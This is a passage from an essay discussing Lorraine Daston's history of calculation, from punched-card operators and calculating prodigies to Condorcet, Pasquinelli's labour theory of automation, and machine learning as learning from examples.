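Daston argues that machines moved the mental effort of calculation to other people instead of removing it. Some of it went to planners like Comrie and Bolle, and the rest to the operators, who had to pay attention for hours on end. Bolle thought an operator could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and for only fourteen days in a row each month. The operator was to complete 300 cards a day, each with 45 columns, or about 35 columns a minute. That isn't very fast, so she probably spent much of her time reading documents and checking her entries.

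In 1931 the psychologists Lahy and Korngold published a study of women who operated accounting machines for French railways. Each calculation took sixteen steps, from putting the paper in to clearing the numbers. The movements could become automatic with practice, but the operator still had to keep checking the machine, the names and the figures. The psychologists concluded that nobody could keep this up for long without rest. Sadler also found the work exhausting when he helped Mrs Frayne for a morning, as worn cards jammed and tore in the machines.

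This shows that the work was tiring, but Daston goes further and says machines made the strain on attention worse. That claim is harder to support, because people found calculating by hand exhausting too. In 1837 human computers refused an extra hour a day because eight hours of the "oppressive and tedious" work were already more than enough. Cowell, who had run the almanac office for twenty years, thought nobody could do more than five hours of really hard work, which is less than Bolle expected of his operators. Lahy and Korngold studied women using machines, so their results cannot show whether they would have tired more slowly with a pen. Fatigue also wasn't the only limit on output. When Comrie offered a bonus, the hourly output of the office's Burroughs adding machine nearly doubled.

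Daston's claim is more convincing as a description of the working day than of the total effort behind a page of the almanac. An hour at a machine may well have been as draining as an hour with a pen, but Comrie's tabulator added 20 or 30 figures a second, and no one had to do those sums in their head any more. In August 1936 *Handling Figures*, a report in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, credited him with abolishing "much laborious and monotonous mental effort". The lower costs don't prove that people did less work, since an office could save money by using cheaper workers for just as many hours. For the Moon, though, the machine saved so much human arithmetic that "moved" seems the wrong word.

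### A rehearsal for programming?

Daston also calls the planning in these offices a rehearsal for operations research, the use of mathematics to run military and industrial operations, and later for computer programming. Programming can be traced back to this work. In 1932 Comrie described how his tabulator compared a number on each card with the one on the next. When the numbers differed, it stopped feeding cards, printed the total, cleared itself and started again without help from the operator. Columbia University Computing History treats this as the first description of programming. Comrie believed that Brown's enthusiasm for the Moon project first interested the American astronomer Wallace Eckert in punched cards. In 1933–34 Eckert built a switch that took his machines through a series of operations automatically.

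A packet of forms left some decisions to people that a programmer has to write into the instructions in advance. When a junior reached the end of a line, she could ask what to do next, and a supervisor who noticed something odd could change the plan. Comrie seems to have understood this difference. According to a story from the mathematician Garry Tee, when Comrie inspected the Harvard Mark I, a large automatic calculator, after the Second World War, he asked which part selected between two courses of action. The machine had no such part, and its designer took nearly a year to add one.

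The link to operations research is weaker, because in the lecture Daston points out a resemblance but names nobody who took the methods from one field to the other. One small almanac office and one railway can show that such planning existed around 1930, but not how common it was. Comrie was hardly typical, since he was one of the first people to use punched cards for science. But the same skill was used on a much larger scale in New York, where from 1938 the mathematician Gertrude Blanch led the mathematical work of the Mathematical Tables Project, a relief scheme that employed 450 clerks.

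Daston looks for the forerunners of programmers among the supervisors of human computers. But the six women who set up problems on ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s, had all been human computers. They had learned how to break calculations into steps by doing them, so human computers may have had more analytical intelligence than Daston credits them with.

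## Whether calculation counts as intelligence

In the eighteenth century it was normal to admire people for calculating well. The 1778 dictionary of the Académie Française illustrated the word *calculateur* with the sentence "This astronomer is a great and good calculator." Some philosophers thought intelligence was itself a kind of calculation. Daston wrote about this view in *Enlightenment calculations* (1994) and returned to it in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (2007), the printed version of a lecture she gave in May 2006. The details below come from that lecture and her later remarks.

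### Thinking as calculation

The idea grew out of John Locke's theory that our ideas come from experience. In 1746, Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, a French philosopher and priest, argued that thinking consists of taking ideas apart, comparing the pieces and combining them in new ways, which he called "analysis". On this view, a genius does what everybody else does, but takes ideas apart more finely and finds more new combinations. His book on the language of calculation, *La Langue des calculs*, came out in 1798, eighteen years after his death, as Swetz notes in *Mathematical Treasure*.

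The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–94), a mathematician and politician, applied this idea widely. He sketched universal languages, classification systems and a system of legal contracts, all based on counting combinations. Daston compares calculation, as he understood it, to a telescope for reason. We can tell by reason alone that a court is less likely to convict an innocent person if it requires a larger majority, but we need calculation to find how large the majority should be. In 1785 Condorcet calculated that a just society should require a probability of 144,767/144,768, or about 0.999993, that a conviction is right.

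A hypothetical jury shows how such a figure could determine the majority required. If each juror independently reaches the right verdict nine times out of ten, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, each vote in the margin for conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 9. A margin of five votes gives odds of 59,049 to 1, which falls short of Condorcet's standard, while a margin of six gives 531,441 to 1, which meets it. A jury of twelve would therefore have to vote at least nine to three to convict.

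Condorcet rejected calculations that conflicted with "common reason", and Daston told Gross in January 2020 that this was typical of his time. When probability theory contradicted the judgment of reasonable people, mathematicians corrected the theory. In the twentieth century the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman instead used probability theory to show where people reason badly.

Condorcet also wanted every child to calculate, because he thought it taught them what it is like to see for themselves that something is true. In a textbook for the public elementary schools he hoped to see, he gave the example of three plus four equals seven. A child has good reason to believe this if they remember understanding it, but not if they only remember repeating it. So he wanted teachers to explain the numbers from one to ten "by intelligence and by reason" and never have pupils memorise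 them. According to the 2020 interview, he also advised against learning the multiplication tables by rote, because that would be "merely mechanical". Daston thinks he also had a political aim, since citizens who knew what a clear idea was would be harder for demagogues to fool.

He still wanted children to practise until calculation became a habit, but each time they were to think again of the numbers as collections of units. He even distrusted algebraic formulas, which save effort but may weaken the mind through disuse. Daston calls this kind of practice a "spiritual exercise", the historian Pierre Hadot's term for the routines by which ancient philosophers trained themselves.

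Daston says that calculation in the Enlightenment "had not yet become mechanical", but Condorcet's warning to teachers against mindless calculation suggests that he already thought it possible. He regarded it as a failure of teaching, whereas Prony, only a few years later, welcomed it as a way to get reliable tables.

### From accomplishment to drudgery

Condorcet contributed to the reform that gave Prony his task. He and four others co-wrote the Academy of Sciences' report on a new unit of measure. He died in a prison cell in March 1794, around the time Prony's human computers were starting work. In the 2006 lecture, Daston attributes calculation's later loss of standing mainly to who did it. Once low-paid workers and then machines had taken over large calculations, educated people came to see calculation as numbing work better left to others.

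Drudgery alone can't explain the change, because astronomers had complained about calculation long before anyone divided it up. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, called it "labour harder than thrashing" in the seventeenth century, but he still considered it an astronomer's own work. The change was also slow. When the Astronomical Society gave Babbage a medal in the 1820s for the Difference Engine, its speaker praised him for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process", so at least one admirer of the machine still thought calculation took intellect.

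### The prodigies and the cashiers

People who could do enormous sums in their heads lost standing too. The German Historical Institute's announcement of Daston's November 2017 lecture, *What Kind of Intelligence Calculates?* (2017), put "prodigies" alongside "drudges" and "machines" in the subtitle. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, biographers of Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère told stories about their mental arithmetic as early signs of genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, psychologists and mathematicians argued that these men were exceptions and that most prodigies never became great mathematicians. Daston points out that this argument often appeared in books about calculating machines.

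Her main example is Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who later became famous for intelligence tests. In the 1890s he tested two calculating prodigies, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi, who had already interested a commission of the Academy of Sciences. Binet also read about earlier cases and decided that prodigies formed a "natural family". In his view, they came from poor homes with no history of such talent, showed it early, were otherwise unremarkable or even backward, and as adults were like "children who did not age".

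He also arranged a contest between one of the prodigies and four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits.

Binet concluded that the prodigies were remarkable for their memory and their "force of attention", at least where numbers were concerned. The contest with the cashiers makes this plausible. Multiplying 47 by 6 only requires adding 240 and 42, which an experienced cashier can do at once. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the ordinary method takes sixteen small multiplications, and anyone working without paper has to remember the results and keep track of which ones are left. The cashiers probably knew their small products as well as the prodigy did, but they fell behind when there was too much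 to remember.

A contest among five people can't show that memory and attention fully explain the prodigies' skill, and a prodigy may also know shortcuts that a cashier doesn't. Binet's findings also can't show that machines caused the prodigies' loss of prestige, which is the connection Daston draws. If most prodigies were ordinary at everything else, psychologists had a reason to separate calculation from intelligence even without good machines. The machines probably made that conclusion easier to accept.

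Théodule Ribot, a professor at the Collège de France, thought that the ability to keep one's attention on boring work separated civilised people from "savage" ones, and also from vagabonds and thieves. Psychologists of the time used sums to test this ability and to measure mental fatigue. Calculation no longer proved that a person was clever, but doing it for hours still took a kind of willpower that psychologists rated highly.

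### Did calculating machines suggest artificial intelligence?

Daston argued in 2017 that when machines took over calculation, people stopped seeing it as a sign of intelligence, and so did not conclude that the machines were intelligent. People already called calculation mechanical, and good machines made their operators look mechanical as well. By the 1920s the machines were so reliable that "automatic" had come to mean "accurate", and careful thought no longer seemed to be what prevented errors.

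Daston (2018) drew the same conclusion in a review of Matthew Jones's history of calculating machines. Jones found that a few inventors, such as Charles Stanhope, had entertained the idea that a calculating machine embodied thought, but that most had not. This is a little surprising, since so many eighteenth-century philosophers believed that thinking was calculation. One reason may be that Condorcet's sort of calculation required somebody to see that three and four make seven, while a set of wheels can reach 7 without seeing anything. The machines of his day also calculated poorly, and by the time they had improved, the idea that thinking was calculation had gone out of favour.

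For artificial intelligence to make sense, then, people had to change their minds about both calculation and intelligence. Daston thinks that reducing intelligence to calculation had to seem both possible and desirable. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), which she wrote with five co-authors, describes part of this change. It came out of the project on Cold War strategists that also led to *Rules*. Heron explains that the strategists feared leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to fallible human judgement, so they saw the algorithm's mindlessness, which had once ruled it out as a model of reason, as an advantage. Daston adds that the idea of intelligence also changed in the second half of the twentieth century, when cognitive scientists looked for it in processes that the thinker never notices rather than in conscious thinking that people could observe in themselves.

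Daston concludes that calculating machines and AI belong to the same story only in hindsight. This seems right about Prony and Comrie, but less so about Alan Turing, who went from human computers to thinking machines himself. The imaginary machine in his 1936 paper, on which much of computer science rests, imitates a human computer writing figures, and in 1950 he wrote one of the founding papers of AI. In a 1947 lecture he divided the people around a planned electronic computer into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards, and he expected the machine to replace both. These groups are much like Comrie's planners and operators, so the connection with AI already existed in the 1940s, though probably not much earlier.

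### Pasquinelli's objection

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues for a closer connection, using Turing's lecture as part of his evidence. In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) proposes a "labour theory of automation", in which people first divide a job into parts and then somebody builds a machine that imitates the arrangement, as Babbage did with Prony's method. Pasquinelli thinks that AI continues this process, and that it imitates work and social relations more than it imitates the brain. A self-driving car, for example, has to reproduce drivers' countless small decisions, including those based on unwritten local customs.

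Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, and Pasquinelli gives them a separate ancestry rather than tracing them directly to Prony's additions. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, usually considered the first neural network that could learn, was meant to recognise patterns. Rosenblatt drew on statistical methods that psychologists had developed to measure people's abilities, a tradition Pasquinelli traces back to Binet among others. In the book's conclusion, which e-flux republished, Pasquinelli describes machine learning as the automation of those measurements.

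In Daston's account, Binet helped to separate calculation from intelligence, while in Pasquinelli's he helped to make intelligence something that could be measured and calculated. Both accounts can be true, and Pasquinelli's history of mental testing may fill a gap in Daston's by suggesting one way intelligence came to look like calculation again.

Pasquinelli has claimed more support from Daston than she gives him. In the outline of a June 2020 seminar, *Cambridge, 17 Jun. Summer School Histories of AI*, he wrote that Daston, Jones and the historian Simon Schaffer had shown that machine intelligence emerged from the automation of hand calculation. Daston partly invites this reading in her lecture, where she calls AI and the division of labour "twinned at birth" in a heading. But she tells that familiar story to question it, and by the end she says that calculating machines did nothing to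 advance the idea of intelligence as calculation.

Daston and Pasquinelli agree that organising workers came before building the machine, at least in Babbage's case, but they disagree about whether that explains AI. Daston thinks there was a break, because taking over supposedly mindless work couldn't make a machine look intelligent. Pasquinelli thinks talk of intelligent machines is largely a myth that hides the workers behind them, so he considers the change in ideas much less important than the continuity in the work. They also use "analytical intelligence" differently. Daston means the skill of planners such as Comrie, while Pasquinelli attributes it to the work itself and the people who do it.

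Pasquinelli is more convincing about labour than about the division of labour. A translation program depends on the work of human translators, but it learns from their finished translations, which show little of how they divided the job. Nobody first has to break translation into simple steps, as Prony's mathematicians did with the calculation of logarithms. Rosenblatt's use of statistics from mental testing shows where some of his methods came from, but it doesn't mean that his network copies the way a workplace was organized.

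### Babbage and Wittgenstein

In *Rules*, Daston contrasts Babbage's idea of following a rule with that of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. She had drawn the same contrast in an earlier lecture, "Algorithms before Computers", which Active Archives transcribed. The transcript is undated, but she gave a lecture of that title in Seattle in April 2017, according to the Simpson Center's *Algorithms Before Computers* (2017).

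For Babbage, a good enough rule needs no interpretation. An engine adds 2 by turning its wheels two places. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. All the earlier examples fit the pupil's understanding of the rule, and if the teacher explains it with another rule, the pupil can misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule is a custom, like playing chess, which people learn by training in a community that already does it.

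Babbage could reply that his engine would never write 1,004 as long as it works properly, but somebody has to know what working properly means. Brunel's worn Arithmometer, which gave wrong answers in one position of its dials, moved exactly as its parts made it move. Its results were mistakes only because Brunel and his contemporaries shared a practice of addition. In *From algorithmic thinking to thinking machines*, Pasquinelli uses Wittgenstein in a similar way against early AI researchers, who he thinks assumed that a machine that carries out a rule can also interpret it.

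Daston says Wittgenstein brought the history of rules full circle, because even the most mechanical rules turn out to depend on practice. But his point applies to rules in general and would have been just as true in Babbage's time. For Daston's purposes, it helps explain why thin rules can seem to need no judgement. A community has usually trained its members so well that they all apply the rule the same way without thinking.

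### Examples instead of rules

Daston ends the lecture by suggesting that the old sense of a rule as a model may be "alive and well" in machine learning. Researchers had spent decades trying to write rules by which computers could recognise patterns or translate languages, with disappointing results. They did much better when they gave computers thousands of examples, as fifteenth-century arithmetic books had given their readers. Daston says that researchers had abandoned "AI" for machine learning, but by AI she means only programs with hand-written rules. Machine learning was already part of the field when she spoke, and most people now count it as AI.

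The florin problem shows how this works. Suppose a program multiplies a number of florins by an adjustable number, which starts at 0.5. Given the example that 3 florins are worth 2 francs, it predicts 1.5, which is too low, so it raises the adjustable number slightly. After enough examples, that number settles close to ⅔, and the program values 20 florins at about 13⅓ francs without having been given the rule of three. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, adjust billions of numbers in a broadly similar way. They came after Daston's lecture, but they fit her comparison at least as well as the systems she had in mind.

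The comparison fits what such a program learns better than how it learns. Each adjustment follows a fixed procedure of the kind Babbage would have recognised, so the program learns by a very thin rule. The examples also differ. Benedict's monks had one abbot to imitate and sculptors had one admired statue, whereas a program learns from huge numbers of cases, most of which nobody has picked out as worth imitating. In this respect machine learning seems closer to the arithmetic book than to the spear bearer.

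In the January 2020 interview with Gross, Daston also worried about learning from past cases. People have to do it too, she said, but their deepest intuitions about justice can change greatly within a lifetime. A program trained on old decisions could keep applying standards that people have since given up. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rules and Algorithms* (2024) records a June 2024 event at which she was still discussing algorithms and their alternatives, with Audrey Borowski.

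### The people behind the machines

When Gross asked about the unseen workers behind AI, Daston distinguished two groups. Some work out how to divide a complicated task into tiny steps, as Prony's mathematicians and Comrie did. Others correct the machines' mistakes, such as Facebook's moderators, who remove objectionable posts the algorithms missed. She compared the moderators to the people who checked and proofread the *Nautical Almanac*, and said that histories of calculation had mostly left such workers out. Their jobs are low in status and poorly paid, but often require a good deal of judgement.

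Like Benedict's abbot, moderators deal with the exceptions. But the abbot had the authority to change what the rule required, and a moderator may face equally difficult cases with far less freedom to decide them.

Gross had been asking mainly about other workers, the people who label images so that programs can learn to recognise what is in them. They don't fit either of Daston's groups very well, because they neither plan the work nor clean up afterwards. Pasquinelli groups them with the moderators, as workers whom companies keep out of sight so that the machines seem to run by themselves. But Daston's comparison with the old arithmetic books suggests that they supply the worked examples, as the schoolmaster used to do.
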